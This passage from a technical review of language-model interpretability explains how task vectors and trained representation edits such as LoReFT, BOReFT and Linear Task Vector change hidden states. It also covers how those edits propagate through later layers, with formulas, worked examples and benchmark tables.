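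Yang and colleagues take the weaker effect of the learning heads as evidence that learning depends on recognition. Averaging over prompts may also weaken the effect, because it mixes pushes towards "positive" with pushes towards "negative", as in Horiba's fixed learning component. The learning heads did better when the task was to write a film review with a requested sentiment, where a model has no short list of labels to recognise.

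The heads that recognise the task lie in deeper layers than those that learn it. Under the logit lens, the correct label scored higher than the incorrect ones after only a few layers, but the labels did not outscore the rest of the vocabulary until much later. An edit near the end of the network can therefore succeed by raising the scores of all the labels together.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B chooses between labels that are arbitrary words, such as "foo" and "bar". It found that about 20 middle-layer heads write the class of each example's sentence into the hidden state at its label. About 90 heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. When the labels are ordinary words for the classes, this circuit carries only the part of the preference that follows the examples and not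 the part that comes from the words' meanings, whereas a single learning direction combines both.

### Each component on its own

Horiba and colleagues also tested whether their two components have the expected effects on SST-2 and SUBJ. They added v_TR or v_TL alone to states from prompts without task information, at five strengths from −1 to 1. They measured how much higher the model scored the labels than all other words, and the correct label than the incorrect one.

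The recognition component changed the preference for labels as a group but barely changed the choice between them. Its effect did not always grow with strength, especially on SST-2. The learning component consistently changed the gap between the labels, but it also affected the preference for labels as a group. Some of that effect arises because the measure sums the exponentials of the label scores. If both scores start at 0 and move to 3 and −3, the sum rises from 2 to about 20, even though their average is still 0.

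These results partly follow from the setup, because the directions and the measures both come from the label words' unembedding vectors. The match is more informative in middle layers, because later layers could have changed the effect. It is also unclear why the learning component had a consistent average effect. A fixed push towards "positive" helps positive reviews and hurts negative ones, so the changes should roughly cancel if there are equal numbers of each. The average effect might come from unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews, or from the model responding unequally to the push on the two kinds.

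### Random directions also help

Horiba and colleagues repeated the search with random directions, because if any two directions worked equally well, the division into recognition and learning would not explain the gains. They used the same number of trials and five random draws. In one version, the directions also had to be at right angles to the recognition and learning components. This time they used the layer where the original vector was most accurate, which makes the comparison fairer than the comparison on new texts.

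Random directions sometimes improved accuracy too. The label directions clearly outperformed them for instruction vectors, but by a smaller margin for vectors built from examples. For vectors built from examples, unrestricted random directions also did better than random directions at right angles to the components. Horiba and colleagues suggest that random directions may help when they happen to overlap with the label directions.

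Such an overlap would usually be tiny, as with the random controls in earlier experiments. With an ordinary projection in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the coefficients of two random components between 0 and 2 would rotate the task vector by little more than one degree, so large gains would be surprising. The output-weighted projection can produce much larger random components, but Horiba and colleagues describe only an orthogonal residual for this control.

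They also looked at which words ranked highest for two random components. The top words were "positive", "negative" and "neutral" for a component from a successful search, and meaningless word fragments for one from an unsuccessful search. This is weak evidence because the calculation first passes each component through the label words' own vectors.

Other studies have found that tuning can make random vectors useful. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched over layers, strengths and positions, and found that language-specific vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on a test of logical inference. The gap was larger on mathematics problems, where language-specific vectors scored 65.87 and random ones 62.43. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions partly succeeded on film-review sentiment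 but failed on summarising posts and on writing in a grandiloquent style. At least in simple classification, then, an improvement after a search is poor evidence that the searched directions encode the task.

### Mixing several steering vectors

Searching within one task vector limits the edit to strengthening or weakening what that vector already contains. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, instead search over mixtures of five steering vectors:

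h' = h + α₁v₁ + … + α₅v₅

For reasoning tasks, the vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. For safety tasks, they represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. Each vector comes from contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones. Coefficients range from −2 to 2, so the edit can suppress or strengthen a trait. The method applies the same mixture to several layers at once. It also holds no part of the hidden state fixed, except directions outside the span of the five vectors.

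The search uses 400 trials but only 12 labelled examples. To avoid overfitting, Han and colleagues reward increases in the log-probability of the right answer on examples the model initially got wrong, rather than simply maximising accuracy. Fixing an error typically earns 1 to 3 points. They subtract about 20 points if a correct answer becomes wrong and 10 if the model becomes less confident in it, so a mixture that fixes three errors but makes one correct answer wrong scores below zero.

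The mixture improved the score in all 27 combinations of nine tasks and three models, by 0.2 to 29.5 points. It beat the best single vector in 24 of them, though the search for that vector covered only 20 options. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for predicting the output of code rose from 59.1 to 72.3. The same search with the safety vectors still raised that score to 65.4, but lowered the scores for social reasoning and arithmetic by 2 to 3 points. The choice of vectors matters, although here too an unrelated subspace sometimes helped.

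The coefficients are not always easy to interpret. For code, the search increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which seems reasonable for a task with one right answer. But when the aim was to reduce social bias, it lowered the coefficient for fairness and relied most on honesty. The edits also reduced accuracy on a separate grammar test by about 2.4 per cent, averaged over the nine tasks.

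Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026), in *BOReFT*, train the subspace itself by gradient descent and only then search within it by Bayesian optimisation.

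## Edits whose coefficients are fitted by training

Trying out values one by one is practical for only a few coefficients, but gradient descent can fit millions of numbers at once, so it can train the subspace together with the values the edit writes into it. Several methods of this kind build on LoReFT (Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT), which *ReFT* (2024) introduced as an alternative to training a model's weights that trains fewer parameters.

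### The LoReFT formula

LoReFT changes a hidden state h to

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. The rows of R are orthonormal, which means that they have length one and are at right angles to one another, so RRᵀ = I. Rh gives the state's r coordinates along these rows, and Wh + b gives the values that replace them. Multiplying both sides by R confirms the replacement:

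Rh' = Rh + RRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

The projector onto the rows of R is P = RᵀR. Applying I − P to the edited state gives

(I − P)h' = (I − P)h + (Rᵀ − RᵀRRᵀ)(Wh + b − Rh) = (I − P)h

because RᵀRRᵀ = Rᵀ. The edit therefore changes only the r coordinates and preserves everything at right angles to them.

For an example with two dimensions and one row, let R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, −1) and b = 4. The direction perpendicular to R is (−0.8, 0.6).

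| State h | Coordinate Rh | New coordinate Wh + b | Edited state h' | Coordinate at right angles, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | (3.8, 3.4) | −1 |
| (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | 2.2 | (0.52, 2.36) | 1 |

Both states start with the same coordinate along R but end with different ones, because Wh depends on the whole state, including the part that the edit preserves. If W were zero, both would end at 4, and the edit would be equivalent to setting the coefficients, with b = R(μ + Σ α*ₖθₖ). Replacing Wh + b with Rh_source transplants the coordinates along R from another run. LoReFT adapts this operation from distributed alignment search, a method that trains R to find where a model encodes a concept.

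### What LoReFT trains, and its results in 2024

The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to make the correct output more probable. The edit applies to the first few and last few positions of the prompt, at certain layers. Each of these layers has its own R, W and b, and the edited positions in that layer can share them. The researchers used development data to choose the layers and the number of positions. Since that number is fixed, the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

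*ReFT* compared LoReFT with LoRA, which trains low-rank additions to a model's weights, and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The commonsense figures are average accuracies over eight benchmarks, and the arithmetic figures over four. The instruction-following figure is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Task and model | LoRA | DoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
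| Commonsense, LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA 13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Commonsense, Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Commonsense, Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | – | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | – | 49.6 |
| Instruction following, Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | – | 85.6 |

For commonsense reasoning in LLaMA 7B, LoReFT trained about 2 million parameters, or 0.031 per cent of the model's total, compared with 0.826 per cent for LoRA. Training it on only 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one graphics card, and it still scored 81.9 on instruction following. *ReFT* suggests that LoReFT did worse at arithmetic because the model has to write out a long solution, and an edit to the prompt has less effect as the output gets longer.

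DiReFT, a simpler version of LoReFT, adds a trained update without subtracting the old coordinates and does not require orthonormal rows. It scored about one point lower on commonsense reasoning, so most of the benefit does not depend on replacing the coordinates exactly.

### Later comparisons

The LoRA and DoRA scores in the table come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of LoReFT's lead. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to follow instructions and found that LoRA and DoRA performed about equally well once both had suitable learning rates. If a well-tuned LoRA also matched DoRA on the commonsense benchmarks, LoReFT's lead over LoRA would shrink from 2.8–5.8 points to 1.4–2.1 points.

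*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a different use, making Gemma-2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. Another language model graded the answers on use of the concept, relevance and fluency. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Fine-tuning methods, which the paper takes to include LoReFT, came second, and most other ways of steering hidden states did worse. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still described LoReFT with four rows as a competitive baseline on this benchmark.

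Rankings on AxBench can change with the set-up. Wu and colleagues found that steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive, but Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) brought its performance close to LoRA's by using a supervised procedure to select and label the features.

*Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that LoReFT is too uniform for correcting individual facts because it updates every state along all r directions. The paper instead gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, so the edit can be strong for one input and weak for another. A weight of 0 leaves the state unchanged along that direction.

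### A subspace chosen to lower the loss

Yan and colleagues estimated task vectors from a model's own states, then edited the states along those vectors to test whether the model used them. LoReFT, which has a different purpose, keeps whichever directions lower the training loss, whether or not the model already used them for the task. W can also carry information from the rest of the state into the subspace, a calculation the original model may never have performed.

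*ReFT* suggests that its method may work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the trained edit can control the output, but weak evidence that the model had already encoded the task in the edited subspace. The edit can also add knowledge from its training data, which consisted of about 170,000 examples for the commonsense tasks.

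### Searching a trained space of edits

BOReFT uses the LoReFT formula to find a word or molecule that scores highly on an external test. Agarwal and colleagues train R and W on many targets at once and then keep them fixed, so that only b varies:

h'(b) = h₀ + Rᵀb

Here h₀ is the edited state when b is zero. The edit has 64 rows and happens once, after the first layer, at a marker token near the start of the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues say that they are not trying to recover structure the model already has.

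During training, a small network computes a separate b for each target from an encoding of the target and its description. Training has three aims:

- The model should produce the target when it receives that target's b.
- The values of b should stay close to a common distribution, which keeps the space compact.
- The edited model's outputs should resemble those of the unedited model when the prompt includes the target's description.

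Bayesian optimisation then searches the smallest box that contains the values of b for all the training targets.

In the first test, Llama-3.2-1B had to guess a hidden word and received only a similarity score after each guess. Agarwal and colleagues trained the space on 3,072 words with definitions and allowed 500 scored guesses per search. They ran each method three times on each of five words outside the training set. BOReFT found the word in 8 of the 15 runs, and the next best method found it in 3. On five words from the training set, BOReFT succeeded in 6 runs, compared with 7 for a method that lists earlier guesses and their scores in the prompt. Ten words are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

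A search took about 6 minutes, compared with 21 for a method that updates weights as it searches, but the 6 minutes exclude the time spent training the edit space. The result also depended on the size of the box. Agarwal and colleagues extended its sides by a tenth of a typical spread in b, which multiplied its volume by about 470,000 because the box has 64 dimensions. BOReFT then found the held-out words in only 4 runs.

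Mixtures of trained edits did not reliably produce mixtures of meanings. When b was around halfway between its values for two words, the model's average output was typically 0.338 away from the corresponding mixture of the words' embeddings. Always producing the nearer word would have put the output 0.365 away, only slightly farther.

For molecules, Agarwal and colleagues kept the weights of a chemistry version of Qwen2.5-3B fixed, trained the edit space on 1,024 molecules with descriptions, and searched for molecules with high predicted activity on three proteins. The table gives the average best score from five runs, with the highest single score in brackets. The last column shows the earlier method with the highest average, without extra training on the 1,024 molecules.

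| Protein | BOReFT | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | 0.645 (0.782) | 0.965 (1.000) |
| GSK3β | 0.446 (0.670) | 0.470 (0.630) |
| JNK3 | 0.370 (0.940) | 0.356 (0.410) |

The small lead on JNK3 comes from one exceptional run. Without it, BOReFT's average would be about 0.23.

### Four numbers per layer

Training can also fit just the strengths of vectors that the model has already produced. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, run the model on each worked example separately and record the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers at the last token. Averaging over examples gives two context vectors per layer, a_avg and m_avg. When the model processes a query without examples, the method mixes these with the query's own sublayer outputs, a and m:

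h_next = h + (λ₁a_avg + β₁a) + (λ₂m_avg + β₂m)

The mixing happens at every layer and token position. The model runs as usual when both λs are 0 and both βs are 1. Gradient descent adjusts the four numbers in each layer to make the examples' correct labels more probable. Llama 2 7B has 128 such numbers, and fitting them takes one or two minutes on one graphics card.

Any β other than 1 rescales everything that the sublayer writes, including information about the current word, so no part of the hidden state is protected.

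Li and colleagues tested nine text classification tasks in Llama 2 7B, mostly with five labelled examples per class:

| Method | Numbers trained | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 58.1 |
| Whole-state patch from Hendel and colleagues | 0 | 66.2 |
| LoRA | 4.2 million | 73.2 |
| Implicit in-context learning | 128 | 75.1 |
| Examples in prompt | 0 | 76.4 |

The method learns more from labels than ordinary in-context learning does. On the subjectivity task, where guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, examples in the prompt gave 52.6 per cent and the trained mixture gave 73.8 per cent.

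Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.4 per cent, when Li and colleagues gave the examples random labels only while building the context vectors. It fell to 46.9 per cent, well below the model's accuracy without examples, when they used random labels while fitting the λs and βs. The method therefore seems to capture the correct link between texts and labels mainly in the fitted coefficients. The context vectors are still necessary, since replacing them with random noise reduced accuracy to 34.6 per cent.

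### A linear map in place of the examples

In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) fit an edit without gradient descent. They argue that a good task vector should reproduce the label probabilities the model gives when it has examples, so they measure the KL divergence between the two. In tests of four earlier methods, lower divergence generally went with higher accuracy.

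No formula gives the edit with the lowest divergence. Kwon and colleagues therefore match hidden states at the last layer instead, and prove that a small average squared distance between the states guarantees a small divergence. Their method, Linear Task Vector, has three steps:

1. Run 256 unlabelled texts through the model, once alone and once after up to 30 labelled examples.
2. Record the last-layer state at the final token in each run.
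3. Use ridge regression to find a matrix M that predicts, from a text's state without examples, how much the examples change it.

For a new text, the edit is

h' = h + Mh

The added vector Mh varies with the text, so the task isn't represented as one fixed direction. This variation is essential at the last layer, because a fixed vector changes the label scores by the same amounts for every text and no later layer can adapt its effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over eight classification tasks was 63.5 per cent without any edit. The matrix raised it to 75.2 per cent, while a fixed vector lowered it to 55.7 per cent. A small neural network in place of M reached 77.7 per cent, but fitting it required gradient descent.

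The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the eight tasks. The best earlier method is the highest-scoring of four methods used without gradient training, including Hendel's and Todd's. The trained mixture is Li and colleagues' method with fitted λs and βs.

| Model | No examples | Best earlier method | Linear Task Vector | Trained mixture | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
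| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 82.7 |

Kwon and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement of 9.2 per cent across eight benchmarks and five models. However, 9.2 is the lead in percentage points for Llama 2 13B alone, and the average lead over the best earlier method in each model is about 5.7 points. The trained mixture beats Linear Task Vector in both Llama 2 models.

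Fitting the matrix for Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds. Classifying a text then took 0.023 seconds, about a tenth of the time needed with examples in the prompt, so the time saved exceeds the fitting time after roughly 210 texts.

Linear Task Vector has no projector and is not designed to preserve any remainder. Ridge regression still limits what it can change, because Mh is always a combination of the 256 differences between states with and without examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves at least 3,840 of the 4,096 dimensions unchanged. Those dimensions need not be the ones that carry information about the current word, and with enough texts the edit could change every dimension.

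Linear Task Vector works much less well when the answer is long. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 22.3 per cent without examples and 49.7 per cent with them. The best version of the method, which Kwon and colleagues fitted and applied at every generated token, reached 28.6 per cent. Fitting the matrix only at the first token but applying it at every token reduced accuracy to 1.6 per cent.

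## How the edited state changes in later layers

Most of the edits described so far change the hidden state at a single layer, but the model computes its answer from the state after the last layer. The effect of an edit therefore depends on the attention heads and MLPs in between, which take the edited state as input. Their updates can strengthen the edit, change its direction or cancel it.

### One layer after the edit

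The worked example moved the state from (1.1, 0.52, 4) to (−0.4, −0.69, 4), a change of δ = (−1.5, −1.21, 0). Every later sublayer adds an update u to the state. At the end of the network, the edited and unedited runs differ by

δ + Σ (u_edited − u_unedited)

The first term is the edit itself, which the skip connection (the "h +" in each layer's formula) carries forward unchanged. The sum is the total change in the later sublayers' outputs caused by the edit. The third entry of δ is zero, so the orthogonal remainder is the same in both runs right after the edit, but it can differ after the next update.

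The remainder already looks different to the next sublayer, because normalisation comes first. Dividing each state by its length gives:

| | State | Length | State divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1.1, 0.52, 4) | 4.18 | (0.26, 0.12, 0.957) |
| After the edit | (−0.4, −0.69, 4) | 4.08 | (−0.10, −0.17, 0.981) |

The edit doesn't change the third entry, but the entry's normalised value rises from 0.957 to 0.981 because the new mixture is closer to the centre of the triangle, so the state is shorter. Moving the state to the corner for task 3 would lengthen it and lower the value to 0.894. RMSNorm causes the same relative change as dividing by length. With LayerNorm, the third value rises from 1.40 to 1.41.

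The change is small here because most of the state lies outside the task plane. In Llama 3 8B, the subspace of 12 word tasks contained about 55 per cent of the variation in the states at the best layer. Deleting that part would shorten a typical centred state by about a third. If μ were zero, normalisation would then enlarge the rest by about half. A large μ reduces this enlargement.

The next MLP can turn this into a real difference in the remainder. Suppose one of its hidden units adds the first and third normalised entries, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise. That unit outputs 0.22 in the unedited run and 0 in the edited run. If the MLP doubles this output and adds it to the third entry, that entry becomes 4.44 in the unedited run and stays at 4 in the edited run, so the remainders differ one layer after the edit.

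Experimenters usually want later sublayers to combine the edited task information with the current word, because an edit that changes the task has to change how the model processes that word. The formula for the edit only guarantees that these sublayers start from the right word.

### How the edit reaches other tokens

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each normalised state. It compares queries with keys to set the attention weights, then uses these weights to average the values. Editing the state at one position therefore changes that position's query in the next layer, which affects which earlier tokens the head attends to. It also changes the key and value that later positions use.

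Later tokens receive the edit only in layers after the edited one, because their attention heads use the original keys and values up to that layer. The examples in the prompt also remain available at unedited positions, so later layers can in principle infer the original task again and write it back into the edited state. This mostly did not happen within one forward pass in the conflict test that Hendel and colleagues ran in 2023. An edit can wear off over longer stretches of text, as when 16 new coin tosses undid a steered belief in two of the models described earlier.

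When an experimenter edits every position, the edits also mix, which may explain some of the remaining error in the small transformers. Using the same target mixture at every position would remove this source of error.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also oppose a change. When researchers remove part of a model and later parts compensate, they call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that another layer often made up some of the loss. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely word.

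In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. The rest of the model usually compensated only partly for the missing head, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcompensated. Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation, which could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the output.

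In the worked example, deleting the whole task part leaves (0, 0, 4), and the third normalised entry rises from 0.957 to 1. If that entry also supports the right answer, normalisation offsets some of the loss without any learned response.

Neither study edited a task subspace, so how much later layers compensate for such an edit is unknown. If removing the task part hardly changes the output, the model may not need that part, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. One could check for compensation by measuring the task coefficients again at each later layer, using that layer's own mean and task vectors. A return towards the original values would indicate that the model had inferred the task again.

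### Two MLPs that could compute the mixture

The edits in small transformers produced predictions close to the target mixtures. Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this from the edited state, by constructing two layers that would. The construction sets the output of attention to zero, so each position works by itself, and leaves out LayerNorm. It assumes that the state is exactly

h = μ + Σ αₖθₖ + ν

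with coefficients that are nonnegative and sum to one, and ν the vector for the current token.

The first MLP is a lookup table with one hidden unit for each pair of a task and a token. The unit for task k and token a computes

ReLU(αₖ + [1 if the current token is a, otherwise 0] − 1)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For the current token, the 1s cancel and the unit outputs αₖ. For any other token it outputs zero, because αₖ − 1 is never positive. With two tasks, two symbols, a current symbol "a" and coefficients (0.2, 0.8), the units give:

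| Unit | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, symbol a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Task 1, symbol b | −0.8 | 0 |
| Task 2, symbol a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Task 2, symbol b | −0.2 | 0 |

Each unit multiplies its output by the prediction stored for its pair. If "a" follows "a" with probability 0.99 in task 1 and 0.2 in task 2, the sum is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.358, which is the correct mixture. The MLP also subtracts the old task and token vectors, so the state then holds μ and the prediction.

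The second MLP takes logarithms because the softmax at the end of the network exponentiates every score. Scores of 0.358 and 0.642 would give "a" a probability of 0.43, while scores of ln 0.358 and ln 0.642 give exactly 0.358. The MLP can only approximate the logarithm, using short straight segments. If every logarithm is within 0.01 of the true value, no probability is off by more than about 0.02. The approximation requires every symbol's probability to be above some minimum, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

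The units can separate tasks from tokens only if the task and token vectors are linearly independent. Centred task vectors sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent. Yan and colleagues solve this by adding the same vector to every θₖ and subtracting it from μ, which leaves every state unchanged because the coefficients sum to one. They also assume that a linear map can remove μ without affecting the other vectors, and they choose the unembedding to suit the construction.

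The lookup table would easily fit in the real models. With three tasks and six symbols, it needs 18 hidden units, and each MLP in the Markov model has 512. The theorem does not establish whether training finds anything like this table.

The construction also shows why an edit that leaves the triangle can have strange effects. Adding θ₃ to a state at the corner for task 3 gave coefficients of (−0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Each unit that pairs task 3 with a wrong symbol would then output 1.67 − 1 = 0.67 instead of zero. With six symbols, the five wrong units would together output twice as much as the right one, so the prediction would mostly reflect the wrong symbols. A trained model may behave differently, but the theorem gives no guarantee for coefficients outside the triangle.

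### Training a vector for one layer

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured what later layers of pretrained models do to an added vector. They trained this vector, θ, rather than taking it from the model's own states. They added θ to the hidden state on prompts without examples and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable. The model's weights stayed fixed, so for a single layer and position in Llama 3.1 8B they trained 4,096 numbers. Training lasted at most ten rounds of 100 prompts each and stopped early if accuracy on separate prompts did not improve.

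They tested seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms, film-review sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This table gives average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Where the vector is added | Whole-state patch | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
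| Last token, every fourth layer | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last five tokens, several layers | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, layer 16, examples in prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

With eight examples in the prompt and no added vector, accuracy was slightly below 80 per cent. The trained vectors had an advantage over the other two methods because they were fitted to correct answers, which came from 240 labelled words in the antonym task. They also used a separate vector for each layer and position, so the drop to 51.4 per cent is surprising. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the three simplest tasks.

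The result for the fourth token is the most relevant to propagation. The fourth token of a film review comes well before the end of the prompt, while the model produces its answer at the last position. The vector can affect the answer only if attention heads after layer 16 carry its effect there. The accuracy of 78.4 per cent shows that they can, at least for a vector trained to use them.

Yang and colleagues also asked which parts of the later layers matter. They multiplied θ by the value and output matrices of every later attention head, added the results, rescaled the sum to the length of θ, and injected it in place of θ. This recovered much of the gain in Llama 3.1 8B and four other models but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. Some failures are expected because the calculation leaves out attention weights and normalisation.

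Removing heads gave a more consistent result. In all eight models, disabling the 10 per cent of later heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer reduced accuracy far more than disabling random heads. Many of these influential heads were in the layers right after the injection. The influential heads also attended more to the last few tokens, where the vector was injected, while random heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt.

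The part of θ that the skip connection carries to the end seems to matter little by itself. When Yang and colleagues replaced θ with the summed head outputs, they added θ back at the last layer to stand in for this part. Omitting that addition made practically no difference to accuracy.

### Rotation, then scaling

The later layers contain many nonlinear steps, but their combined effect on θ could still be close to linear. In that case a single matrix M would describe it:

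(final state with θ) − (final state without θ) ≈ Mθ

To estimate M, Yang and colleagues ran film-review prompts with many copies of θ, each with a little random noise added. Without the noise, every run would use the same vector, and countless matrices would fit equally well.

They then used M to build a new vector. If M is right, adding θ changes the score of a label with unembedding vector w by w·Mθ, which equals (Mᵀw)·θ. The vector

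Mᵀ(w_pos + w_neg)

should therefore raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together. After rescaling, it worked about as well as the trained vector at most injection layers, and the other models gave similar results.

This is good evidence for near-linear propagation on film reviews, the only data Yang and colleagues used for this analysis, but the test is lenient. A smooth function is always close to linear for small enough changes, and the noise only produced vectors near θ. The new vector also only has to raise both labels above the rest of the vocabulary. As the search for better coefficients showed, that can be enough when the state already favours the correct label.

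A mixture of tasks is harder because a linear path cannot, in general, produce the right probabilities. In the two-symbol example, a linear map from coefficients to scores would average the two tasks' log-odds, which gives "a" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.358. It would also tend to give too much probability to answers that neither task supports. Suppose each of two tasks assigns a probability of 0.98 to its own answer and 0.01 each to the other task's answer and an irrelevant word. An equal mixture should leave the irrelevant word at 0.01, but averaging the scores raises it to about 0.05. This might partly explain why patching in mixtures of two task vectors gave irrelevant answers too much probability in Llama-3 8B.

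Any square matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, followed by a stretch along perpendicular axes. In two dimensions, suppose the label words point along (0, 1). A vector added early might be (1, 0), which has no effect on the label scores by itself. Later layers could rotate it to (0, 1) and stretch it to (0, 2). A vector added late might already be (0, 1), so the remaining layers would only have to stretch it.

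When Yang and colleagues applied only the rotation from M to trained vectors for early layers, the vectors became much more similar to the label words' unembedding vectors. The logit lens decoded them to unrelated words before the rotation and to task-related words after it. For later injection layers, the rotation became weaker and scaling accounted for most of the change. The skip connection explains part of this trend, because few updates remain after a late injection and the final state has to resemble the edited one.

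A vector added at layer 8 of 32 changed the label scores in the logit lens only several layers later, while one added at layer 24 changed them immediately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect went from delayed to immediate between layers 18 and 20. When the prompt contained examples and no vector was added, the hidden states began to point towards the label words at the same depth.

Because the task representation rotates between layers, a direction that encodes the task at layer 8 may carry little information about it at layer 24. Projecting a late state onto the early layer's task subspace could therefore make an edit seem to have faded when the model had only moved the information to other directions.

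### Separating the classes before naming them

The hidden state changes in a similar way during an ordinary run with examples. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tracks the last token's state during text classification and distinguishes separability from alignment. The states are separable if a flat boundary can divide them by the labels of their texts. They are aligned if they differ along the direction that the unembedding uses to choose between the labels.

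Hidden states can be separable by label without being aligned with the direction that distinguishes the label words. For example, if positive reviews produce the state (1, 0) and negative reviews produce (−1, 0), a boundary between them is easy to find. But if the output vectors of the two label words differ only in the second entry, the model gives both labels the same score for every review. Transforming the states to (0, 1) and (0, −1) would fix this without making them more separable.

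In Llama 2 70B, averaged over six datasets, separability rose in the early layers and levelled off before alignment rose sharply. Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed separability but raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points, so the model could already distinguish the classes and mainly lacked the connection between them and the label words. More examples improved alignment further. With the labels replaced by symbols such as "@" and "#", alignment rose much less and accuracy fell.

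Different attention heads contributed to each property. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads look for earlier occurrences of the current token and attend to what followed them, so at the final colon of a prompt they attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. The researchers disabled the top 10 per cent of each kind:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy (%) | Main effect on the states |
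|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | – |
| Random | 79.1 | Almost none |
| Previous-token | 33.1 | Less separable |
| Induction | 2.5 | Less aligned, still separable |

This division differs from the one between recognition and learning heads, because alignment includes both ranking the labels above other words and choosing between the labels.

Alignment rose abruptly. For film reviews, the strongest directions of variation decoded to irrelevant words at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most likely word. Later layers mostly kept directions related to the labels and filtered out others. Manually keeping only the ten strongest directions before applying the unembedding raised accuracy by more than 10 points in the layers soon after the rise, where the model had not yet finished filtering. The last few layers partly reversed this filtering, and the unrelated words they brought back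 slightly lowered the logit lens's accuracy.

If an edit is made before alignment rises, later layers can still connect the task to the answer words. An edit made after that point has to point towards the answer words itself, as the late trained vectors did.

### From task to prediction in the Markov model

The change can be studied more closely in the Markov model because its tasks are known exactly. Yan and colleagues predicted the hidden state at each layer from the task, the current symbol, and the model's own output scores for the next symbol. Together these explained 92 to 97 per cent of the variation at every layer.

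The three overlap, since the output scores depend on both the task and the symbol. The researchers therefore also calculated a partial R² for each one:

partial R² = (R² with all three − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

If R² is 0.95 with all three predictors and 0.83 without the task, the partial R² for the task is 0.12 / 0.17, or about 0.71. The other two predictors leave some variance unexplained, and the partial R² is the fraction of it that the task explains.

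| Predictor | Layers 0–1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Output scores | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Current symbol | 0.89–0.94 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.73 |

The figure for the task stayed at about 0.7 at layer 3, where the researchers made their edits. Before layer 2 there is little separate task information to edit, and by the last layer much of it has become part of the prediction.

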